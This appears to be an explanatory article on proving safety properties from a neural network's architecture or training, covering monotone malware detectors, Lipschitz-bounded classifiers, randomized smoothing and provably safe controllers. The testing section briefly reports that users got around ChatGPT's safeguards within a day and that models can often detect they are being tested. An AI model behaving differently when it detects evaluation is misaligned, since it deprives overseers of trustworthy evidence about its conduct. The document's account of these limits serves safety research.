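# Proving that a model's architecture or training process guarantees a safety property

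## What does it mean for safety to follow from how a model is built or trained?

Developers mostly establish that an AI model is safe by testing its behavior after training. A smaller body of research tries to prove mathematically that a model's architecture (the fixed structure of the network) or its training process guarantees a safety property, so that the property is known to hold before anyone runs a test. Researchers often call such systems "safe by design". Existing proofs cover properties such as the stability of an image classifier under small changes to the picture, the privacy of training data, and a robot's ability to stay inside a safe region. Much less has been proved about general-purpose models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that current methods cannot support strong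 assurances about how frontier systems behave.

### Networks, training and the limits of testing

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixels of an image or an encoding of a text, and returns one or more numbers. Its output, written f(x; w), also depends on its weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. The network computes this output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total z. In a ReLU network, that function is max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

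Training is a procedure A that turns a dataset D and random choices r, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, into final weights w = A(D, r). Because of the random choices, two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. Nobody picks the final weights by hand or reads them afterwards as one would read a program.

A test evaluates f(x; w) at a finite list of inputs. Without a further assumption about f, the results don't determine its value at any other input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one could in principle try every input. However, an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A message of forty characters takes about 320 bits, and 2^320 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

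Random sampling does better but can require many test cases. By the standard calculation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a developer needs roughly 7.7/p₀ random test cases to show with 95% confidence that a system fails with probability below p₀, if the true rate is about half that. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would therefore take 7.7 million cases. The result also holds only if inputs in use follow the same distribution as inputs in the test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Attackers are a worse problem because they do not sample at random. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards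 within a day of release. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, models can now often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in the test may not be a fair sample of their behaviour in use.

### Three kinds of claim

Proofs of safety differ in what they range over, and it helps to write the quantifiers out. Let P be the property in question.

An architectural guarantee covers every setting of the weights:

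> for all w: P holds for f(·; w)

Melo and colleagues give a simple example. A network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat might return 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If the last step of the architecture clips the output to between 0 and 1, no choice of weights can produce 1.3. Because this is true for all weights, it holds when the weights are first set at random, after training, and after someone else retrains the model on other data, as long as the clipping step stays in place.

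A training guarantee allows that bad weights exist and shows that a particular procedure avoids them:

> for all datasets D of a stated kind: the probability, over the random choices r, that P holds for f(·; A(D, r)) is at least 1 − δ

When the claim covers every run, "for all r" replaces the probability. Some theorems treat the data as random too. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the outcome of training, is a guarantee of this kind. An early related result is in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011), which studies software agents whose plans are small state machines that change through learning. Gordon proved that certain learning operations preserve certain classes of property, meaning that if the plan satisfied the property before the change, it still does afterwards. An agent restricted to those operations can keep learning indefinitely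 without anyone re-checking those properties.

A certificate concerns one finished model:

> for this particular w*: there is an object c that passes a check, and passing the check implies that P holds for f(·; w*)

Often the certificate is even narrower and covers only inputs close to one particular input. It doesn't cover the model produced by the next training run, and it no longer applies after further training unless someone proves that it still holds. An architectural guarantee, by contrast, implies a training guarantee for every procedure that preserves the architecture.

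Guarantees also differ in strength. A worst-case guarantee allows no exceptions within its assumptions. A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often exceptions occur, but its meaning depends on what the probability is over. Suppose a guarantee states that "with probability 99%, training returns a model that errs on at most 1% of inputs". The 99% is over training runs, so one run in a hundred may produce a model with no bound on its errors. The 1% is over inputs, so even a model from a good run may fail on 1% of them, and these could be exactly the ones an attacker looks for. An asymptotic guarantee shows only that the property holds in the limit, as data or computation grows, so unless it comes with a rate, it covers no model that anyone will build. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, states that worst-case proofs are hard to scale,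 while probabilistic ones suit complex systems better but can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice.

### A small proof in full

Security researchers use one architectural guarantee that is short enough to prove here. A malware detector computes a score from a file's features, such as the permissions an app requests. Attackers pad malicious files with harmless-looking content until the score drops. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces this trick back more than twenty years, to spammers who added "good words" to their messages. The trick would not work on a detector whose score cannot fall when features are added.

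One example is the claim that a single-output ReLU network is monotonic if all its weights except the biases are zero or positive. Monotonic means that if x ≤ y, then f(x; w) ≤ f(y; w), where f(x; w) is the network's output for input x and weights w. Here x ≤ y means that no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of y.

On input x, a unit in the first layer computes ReLU(a·x + b), where a is its list of weights and b is its bias. Moving from x to y changes the total inside the ReLU by a·(y − x). Every entry of a and of y − x is at least zero, so the total cannot fall. ReLU never decreases when its argument increases, so the unit's output cannot fall either. This holds for every unit in the layer, so each number the second layer receives is at least as large for y as for x. The same argument then applies to the second layer and every layer after it. The network's output is a sum with non-negative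 weights plus a bias, so it also cannot fall when the input moves from x to y.

The proof depends only on the signs of the weights, which the designer can fix, and not on the data, the size of the network or the quality of the training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights step by step in the direction that most reduces the error, and without a constraint it would make some of them negative. As Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, designers therefore let gradient descent adjust an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight.

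A softer method leaves the weights unconstrained and adds a penalty to the training objective wherever the output falls as an input rises. The penalty usually applies only at points in the dataset, so monotonicity can fail elsewhere. A developer could then try to certify the trained network, but Sartor and colleagues note that the necessary solvers can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

### What the guarantee costs

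The same restriction limits the functions the network can express. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) proves that a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex. The proof again goes layer by layer. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of two convex functions. Each unit computes such a sum and takes the maximum of that sum and zero.

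Many useful monotone functions are not convex. Mikulincer and Reichman give the example of the square root on the interval from 0 to 1. Every network of this kind is off by at least 1/8 somewhere on that interval. To see why, suppose a convex function N stays within c of √x. Then N(0) is at most c and N(1) is at most 1 + c, so by convexity N(1/4) is at most ¾·c + ¼·(1 + c) = ¼ + c. But the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so N(1/4) must be at least ½ − c. Both can be true only if c is at least 1/8. Adding layers or units does not lower this minimum error. The same problem arises for any score that rises steeply and then levels off.

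Monotone ReLU networks cannot even express every function that is both monotone and convex. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) shows that in these networks, the slope with respect to each input can never decrease as any input rises. The maximum of two numbers is monotone and convex, but it breaks this rule. At (0.5, 0.4), its slope with respect to the first number is 1, and raising the second number to 0.9 drops that slope to 0. However large the network, its average error in approximating the maximum cannot fall below some fixed positive amount. This limitation is awkward for safety scores, because it is natural to want a score to rate something as bad as its worst part.

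Most of this limitation seems to come from one way of enforcing monotonicity, rather than from monotonicity itself. Sartor and colleagues prove that four-layer ReLU networks whose weights are all zero or negative can approximate any monotone function. Each layer reverses the order, and four reversals restore it. Mikulincer and Reichman reach the same generality with four layers of threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. They also find that for some monotone functions, the constrained network needs exponentially many units in the number of inputs, while an unconstrained one needs only polynomially many. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows that an ordinary ReLU network equals one network with non-negative weights minus another, if some of the units can take maximums, so the constraint guarantees monotonicity by ruling out this subtraction.

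### Where the idea comes from

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator, as designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The evidence could include a proof that "a certain training process has guaranteeable safety properties". They do not supply such a proof, and they acknowledge that few formal guarantees exist for frontier systems. The method they describe is still to be discovered and would probably be more expensive than ordinary deep learning. Governments might have to require it above some level of capability.

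The Guaranteed Safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, which dates from the same year, took a similar direction, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a separate research area. Melo and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue for this approach. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But one can build an unlimited number of systems known to have the property by starting with components proven to have it and combining them in ways that preserve it. Their own construction passes every output through a "judge" function and substitutes a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. The proof is then immediate, and the only difficult part is writing the judge.

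### Four questions for any proof

To judge what a proof is worth, it helps to ask which property it establishes, what assumptions it relies on, how much performance is lost in exchange, and which object it is about. The malware detectors show why each question matters.

The property, called monotonicity, is that adding features never lowers the score. This doesn't imply that the network detects malware, because a network that returns zero for every file is also monotone.

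The assumptions concern the attacker and the features. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues for the approach on the grounds that attackers can then fool the detector only by removing the malicious evidence, which is what a defender wants to force them to do. Removing or disguising code is still feasible, though, and Herzog and colleagues put it outside the scope of their guarantee. The approach also assumes that a larger file produces larger features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points to detectors that measure what proportion of a file each byte value makes up. An attacker can lower that proportion just by appending other bytes, and so evade the detector even though the theorem about the network remains true.

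An earlier monotone detector had a drop of about 13% in detection rate, which its developers regarded as the tradeoff for security. Herzog and colleagues avoid most of that loss. Their detector processes each feature with an unrestricted network, takes the maximum across features (the operation that a plain monotone ReLU network cannot learn), and keeps only the final stage monotone. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it, and its accuracy on unattacked files matched that of the best detectors.

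The theorem covers the function from features to score, for any weights. It does not cover the program that extracts the features, which is also part of the deployed product. Malware detectors need regular retraining because malware changes, and a property built into the architecture holds for every new version without further proof. A certificate computed for one set of weights would no longer apply after retraining.

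## Can an architecture make a property hold for every setting of its weights?

A monotone malware detector's score can move in only one direction when an attacker adds features. An architecture can also limit how far a network's output moves when its input changes slightly. Researchers have worked on this for about ten years, mostly with image classifiers, and can now build such a limit into networks with two billion weights.

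### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, an altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier puts it in another category. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups that made it independently in 2013 and 2014.

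Researchers often measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale: a perturbation of length 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or change 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Half that length often brings a modern classifier's accuracy close to zero, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

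Random noise of the same length as a harmful perturbation rarely changes the network's answer, so ordinary testing misses the problem. In adversarial training, developers search for harmful perturbations and teach the network to resist the ones they find. But the search is approximate, and many defences that seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks. A proof has to cover every perturbation up to some length.

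### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes one score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Write F(x) for the list of scores on input x, and ‖δ‖ for the length of a perturbation δ. The Lipschitz constant L of F is the largest factor by which F can magnify a change in its input, so that

> ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for all x and δ

Suppose the top score exceeds the second-highest by a margin m. Before any other category can win, its score and the top score have to meet, so the fall in one and the rise in the other must add up to at least m. The shortest route is to split the distance evenly. The top score falls by m/2, the other rises by m/2, and the list of scores moves by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. Since F magnifies changes by at most L, the input must have moved by at least m/√2 divided by L. Below that distance the answer cannot change:

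> certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

If a network with L = 1 gives a photograph two highest scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the margin is 0.8. No perturbation shorter than 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57, can then change the category, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The calculation needs only the scores, which the network computes anyway.

A design that ensures a Lipschitz constant L ≤ 1 for all weights guarantees only that bound. The certified radius can still be large, small or practically zero.

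### Why designers build the constant in

Nearly every feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but attention layers, which large language models rely on, do not. Ordinary training leaves the constant unknown. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

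If one layer magnifies changes by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together magnify them by at most K₁ · K₂, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an easily computed upper bound for the whole network. This bound is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. For 32 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is 2³², or more than four billion, and dividing a margin by that number gives a guarantee too weak to be useful.

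If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

Most activation functions already meet the condition. The slope of ReLU, for example, is always 0 or 1. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's constant is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.

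Designers usually choose orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². A matrix that shrinks some vectors would also satisfy the bound, but shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, and after thirty layers the scores for different categories might hardly differ. With orthogonal matrices, the bound of 1 can be close to the true constant.

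### Three ways to keep the weights orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step does not respect orthogonality. If W is orthogonal before the step, it generally isn't afterwards.

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. The penalty pulls the weights towards orthogonality while the rest of the objective pulls them elsewhere. Minimizing the penalty fully after every update would take too much computation, so developers run only a few steps. The resulting matrices are only nearly orthogonal, so the method doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

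An architecture can make a property hold for every setting of its weights through reparameterisation. For example, training can adjust an unrestricted matrix θ while the network uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as its weights. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of a matrix is the power series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and transposing it term by term gives exp(A)ᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A). Hence WᵀW = exp(−A) exp(A) = I, so W is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, A has a single free number t, and exp(A) is the rotation by the angle t. A monotone network can use the same method, with training adjusting v and the network using v² as the weight, which is never negative.

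Computing the exponential for every layer and differentiating through it slows down every training step. Once training ends, the developer can store W and run the network at the usual speed. Some versions for convolutional layers truncate the power series, which makes them approximate again.

The remaining method changes the update rule, because an ordinary straight-line step would take W off the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form. W starts out orthogonal. At each step, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the surface, then multiplies W by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in exact arithmetic W stays orthogonal.

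Reparameterisation and surface-following updates are both exact in principle, but only reparameterisation gives a fully architectural guarantee, because its bound holds for all θ. With surface-following updates, the bound holds for all orthogonal W, so the guarantee depends on the optimiser keeping W orthogonal. Someone who retrained such a network with a standard optimiser would lose the guarantee.

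There is fairly encouraging theoretical evidence that this restriction, unlike non-negative weights in monotone ReLU networks, does not leave the network too weak. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every function with that constant, provided each layer adds a correction to its input. The proof covers functions with a single output. It is apparently still an open question whether it extends to functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many categories needs.

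### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small and performed poorly on large image datasets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion weights by updating orthogonal matrices directly.

Hu and colleagues first had to replace convolution, the standard operation of image networks. A convolution recomputes the value at each position as a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same small grid of weights everywhere. For images that wrap around at their edges, they prove that a convolution on a single channel (one of the many numbers the network stores for each position) preserves lengths only if exactly one weight in the grid is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts.

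Each block of the network works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of them by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and multiplies by Rᵀ.
3. It multiplies by another orthogonal matrix M and adds a bias.
4. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

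None of these steps can magnify a difference between two inputs. Added constants cancel, shifts only reorder values, and |a| and |b| are never further apart than a and b. Only the shifts move information between positions. When Hu and colleagues removed them from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow at this scale. But large models train with small updates, for which the first few terms of the exponential's power series are nearly exact. LipNeXt uses three to five terms, depending on the size of the update. The remaining errors accumulate, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data. Between these corrections, the matrices are only approximately orthogonal, even without the rounding errors of low-precision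 arithmetic.

The main test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the classification provably stays the same under any change up to the stated radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 1 and 36/255 (about 0.14).

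| Model | Weights | Clean, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Clean, trained for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

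At radius 1, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by about eight percentage points, but it has roughly forty times as many weights. At the small radius, it leads BRONet by only half a point when BRONet trains on additional computer-generated images. These constrained networks have clearly lower ordinary accuracy than the unconstrained classifier that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022, which gets 88.6% of ImageNet right.

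Making a network larger does raise certified accuracy, but slowly. On a subset of 400 categories, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 8 layers to 64 raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave no further improvement. Among networks with a billion weights, the one with 32 layers did best.

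More weights can lower certified accuracy when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 256 million weights certifies 43.3% of images at radius 108/255, while the version with 64 million certifies 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, and training on generated images raised the larger model's figure to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points.

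### Why training still matters

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, not that it is right. If a network is confident that a photograph of a wolf shows a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will answer "dog" for every nearby picture too. As with monotonicity, a network that ignores its input has the property trivially. If it always returns the same scores, with one class clearly highest, its certified radius is infinite, but it would be right on only about one in a thousand ImageNet images. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because it requires a correct answer as well as a proof. Checking correctness requires labelled test images, so the score is an empirical estimate even though each certificate is a proof.

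The bound of 1 also doesn't ensure large margins. Dividing all the scores of the network with scores of 2.0 and 1.2 by 1,000 leaves its answers unchanged, and the network still satisfies the bound, but the formula now yields a radius of about 0.0006, which is nearly useless. Dividing by the true constant would restore the old radius, but the designer knows only the bound.

The training objective therefore has to reward margins explicitly. For L = 1, a certified radius of ε requires a margin of at least √2 · ε, so one common objective penalises every training image whose margin is smaller. Another subtracts √2 · ε from the correct category's score before computing the usual error, so that category has to score highest even after the subtraction. LipNeXt uses a version that adjusts the subtracted amount for each image based on the highest-scoring incorrect category, and trains for a radius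 1.5 times the test radius.

Training for a larger certified radius lowers clean accuracy. LipNeXt's two-billion-weight model drops from 57.0% clean accuracy to 41.0% when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255. On CIFAR-10, an earlier design called AOL certifies 49.0% of images at radius 108/255, more than LipNeXt does when trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. No architecture can remove this tradeoff entirely, because if a classifier gives different answers for two images a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d.

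### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives the same kind of certificate without restricting the network. It runs any classifier f on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the category that f chooses most often.

Cohen and colleagues derive the radius by asking how badly things could go. Suppose f gives answer A on a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The damage is greatest if the boundary between A and the other answers is flat and perpendicular to δ, because the move then carries as many copies as possible across it. In that worst case the fraction answering A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The fraction stays above one half, and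 A keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is below

> certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a fraction of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

The derivation assumes nothing about f, so the result also holds for every setting of the weights. Brau and colleagues restate it as a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, the smoothed probability of each category, passed through Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Averaging over noise enforces this bound, as orthogonal matrices do in LipNeXt.

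Smoothing can't compute p exactly. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning category and another 100,000 to estimate p. They then replaced the estimate with a lower bound, and declined to certify the image if the bound was below one half. The random noise drawn for any given image has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a bound higher than p.

In ImageNet results at radius 1, smoothing is well ahead:

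| Method | Certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | probabilistic | 57% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues | probabilistic | 77.1% | 54.3% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because Carlini and colleagues used models trained on extra data and certified 1,000 test images, while Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Still, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 result came from a standard 50-layer network without extra data, so extra data alone can't explain LipNeXt's deficit.

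Smoothing also depends on training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier has never seen noisy images. Carlini and colleagues avoided retraining by cleaning each noisy copy with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and passing the result to an ordinary classifier. This certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5.

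The amount of noise is a compromise too. In tests reported in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), noise of σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and none at radius 2, while σ = 1.0 certified 37.4% and 24.0%. Sun and colleagues prove that the noise level may vary from image to image, provided it stays constant within the certified region, and they checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Their system picks a level for each image and certifies that choice by smoothing as well. It certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, which is between the results for the two fixed levels at both radii.

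Hu and colleagues raise two objections to smoothing. The first is that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical. This seems the weaker objection, because the chance can be made much smaller with only a slight reduction in the certified radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 3.81σ at a failure chance of one in a thousand, and about 3.53σ at one in a billion.

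Their other objection, the amount of computation smoothing requires, is harder to answer. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. LipNeXt needs one pass through the network per image. Lin and colleagues cut the computation for smoothing nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, but the certificate then depends on how good that approximation is.

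### Built-in symmetry

A Lipschitz bound is little help with changes such as turning a photograph by 90 degrees, which alters almost every pixel but barely affects the meaning. Designers can instead build in equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. If the output should stay the same, the property is called invariance. One simple construction averages a network's scores over the four quarter-turns of a picture. Turning the picture by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms, so it leaves the average unchanged, whatever the weights. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) builds symmetries such as rotation into the layers by extending the convolution, which is already equivariant to shifts. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) discusses a theorem that a network is equivariant if and only if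 it has this generalised convolutional structure.

The usual alternative is to train an unrestricted network on rotated copies of the data, but *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) notes that the resulting network is only approximately equivariant. Exact equivariance can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that a small network with built-in rotation symmetry, trained on a 90-degree range of orientations, generalises to the remaining orientations. However, the designer has to choose the right symmetry. A digit reader that is provably unaffected by half-turns cannot be trained to tell a 6 from a 9 if one is the other upside down.

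## How can a learned controller be proved to stay inside safe limits?

A controller is the part of a machine that decides how to move it. Each of its outputs changes the state it faces next, unlike an image classifier's answer, which has no effect on the next image. Small errors can add up to a crash even when the error of each decision is bounded, so proofs about controllers usually try to show that a set of states is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

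Write x for the current state, such as a robot's position and speed, and π(x) for the controller's output in that state. The dynamics f give the next state, f(x, π(x)). A set S is forward invariant if

> for all x in S: f(x, π(x)) is in S

This condition concerns only one step, but it applies again after every step. A system that starts in S therefore stays in S forever, which a test of finite length can't establish.

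### A cart on a track

Suppose a cart's position x must stay between −1 and 1, and each step changes the position by the network's output u. The designer adds a final operation that clips u to the range from −1 − x to 1 − x. Adding x to both ends shows that the next position, x + u, lies between −1 and 1. At x = 0.7, the range runs from −1.7 to 0.3. If the network outputs 0.9, the clip reduces it to 0.3 and the cart moves to exactly 1. This holds for any weights, so the guarantee is architectural.

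Suppose wind also moves the cart by up to 0.1 per step in either direction. The old clip lets the network drive the cart to 1, and the wind can then carry it to 1.1. The designer can tighten the clip to the range from −0.9 − x to 0.9 − x. Then x + u lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the wind can take the cart no further than −1 or 1. The cart is safe again for all weights, but the network can no longer aim for positions within 0.1 of either end of the track.

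If the real wind can reach 0.2, the proof fails because its premise about the wind is false, even though the algebra is correct. The clip allows x + u = 0.9, and the wind can then push the cart to 1.1.

The damage this does depends on the motor. If the motor can deliver any push, the clip brings the cart back to 0.9 or less on the next step, before the wind acts, so the cart never gets beyond 1.1. A motor that can move the cart by at most 0.15 per step is strong enough against a wind of 0.1, because at x = 1 the clip requires a push of at least 0.1 towards the centre. But with the same motor and a steady wind of 0.2, a cart that has reached 1.1 drifts outwards by at least 0.05 per step for as long as the wind lasts.

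Because the motor's force is limited, designers also can't choose the safe set freely. If a cart is moving fast near the end of the track, the motor may not be able to brake hard enough to stop it in time, even though its position is still within the limits. Designers have to find a control invariant set, in which every state has at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. For most real machines, finding such a set is much harder than writing the clip.

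### ShardNet and exact constraints

Clipping replaces a number with the nearest number in an interval. When a controller has several outputs, such as the forces of several motors, the equivalent operation is projection, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one. Projection works well when the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside the set. The nearest point is then unique, standard optimisation software can find it, and gradient descent can train the network through the projection. But many permitted sets aren't convex. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the average of the two routes leads into the obstacle.

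Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, extend exact projection to unions of polyhedra, which are convex regions with flat faces. Their network chooses an action as follows:

1. A base network of any design proposes an action.
2. If the action already lies in one of the permitted polyhedra, it stays as it is.
3. Otherwise, a second network estimates the distance from the action to each polyhedron, and ShardNet selects the one with the lowest estimate. It excludes any polyhedron that is empty in the current state.
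4. ShardNet projects the action onto the selected polyhedron.

As long as at least one polyhedron is non-empty, ShardNet always selects a non-empty one and projects the action into it, so the output is permitted for all weights of both networks. If the second network estimates distances badly, ShardNet may move the action further than necessary, which harms performance but not safety.

The polyhedra must contain actions, but safety limits usually apply to states. Chung and Kousik convert limits on states into limits on actions using the dynamics, which they assume to be piecewise linear. They compute every combination of state and action that leads into the safe set, then fix the current state to obtain the permitted actions. For the cart, this gives the interval from −1 − x to 1 − x. The calculation relies on a correct model of the dynamics and a safe set that is control invariant, and they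 acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet.

They tested ShardNet on the double integrator, a textbook system whose state is a position and a speed and whose controller sets the acceleration. In one experiment, the safe set was a union of two polyhedra, and the network had to imitate a given control rule as closely as possible without leaving the set. Ordinary training produced a controller that matched the rule almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000008, but left the safe set from many states. The researchers' earlier repair method, which retrains an unsafe network until it is safe, produced a safe controller with an error of 0.8, compared with 0.3 for ShardNet. Some of that error is probably unavoidable, since the rule itself seems to be unsafe in places.

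In another experiment, which had no ready-made safe set, Chung and Kousik trained a ReLU network with 64 hidden units to output zero or below whenever an action is safe in a given state. They then searched for errors in the learned function and retrained the network until a solver could verify it. The previous method also retrained the network in response to false alarms, which shrank the safe set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik checked each alarm first and obtained a safe set about three times as large.

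They then ran ShardNet controllers from 3,000 starting points for ten steps each. With verified functions, no run broke the limits. With an unverified function, 0.667% of runs violated the safety constraints and 0.167% reached a state with no permitted action. The projection layer was equally exact in all these runs, so the failures occurred because the unverified function's safe set was not invariant. Even for this small system, the learned functions divided the permitted set into 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. ShardNet also has to solve an optimisation problem at each decision, which slows it down.

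### Lyapunov and barrier functions

One way to find an invariant set is to look for a function that behaves like energy in a system with friction. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. In the form that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use for systems that move in steps, it has to satisfy two conditions, where x* is the state in which the system should come to rest:

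> V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
>
> V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than x*

If the conditions hold at every state where V is at most some number ρ, each step lowers V, so the system can't leave this set. Such a set is called forward invariant. With a slightly stronger requirement on how fast V falls, every path that starts in the set also converges to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to x*.

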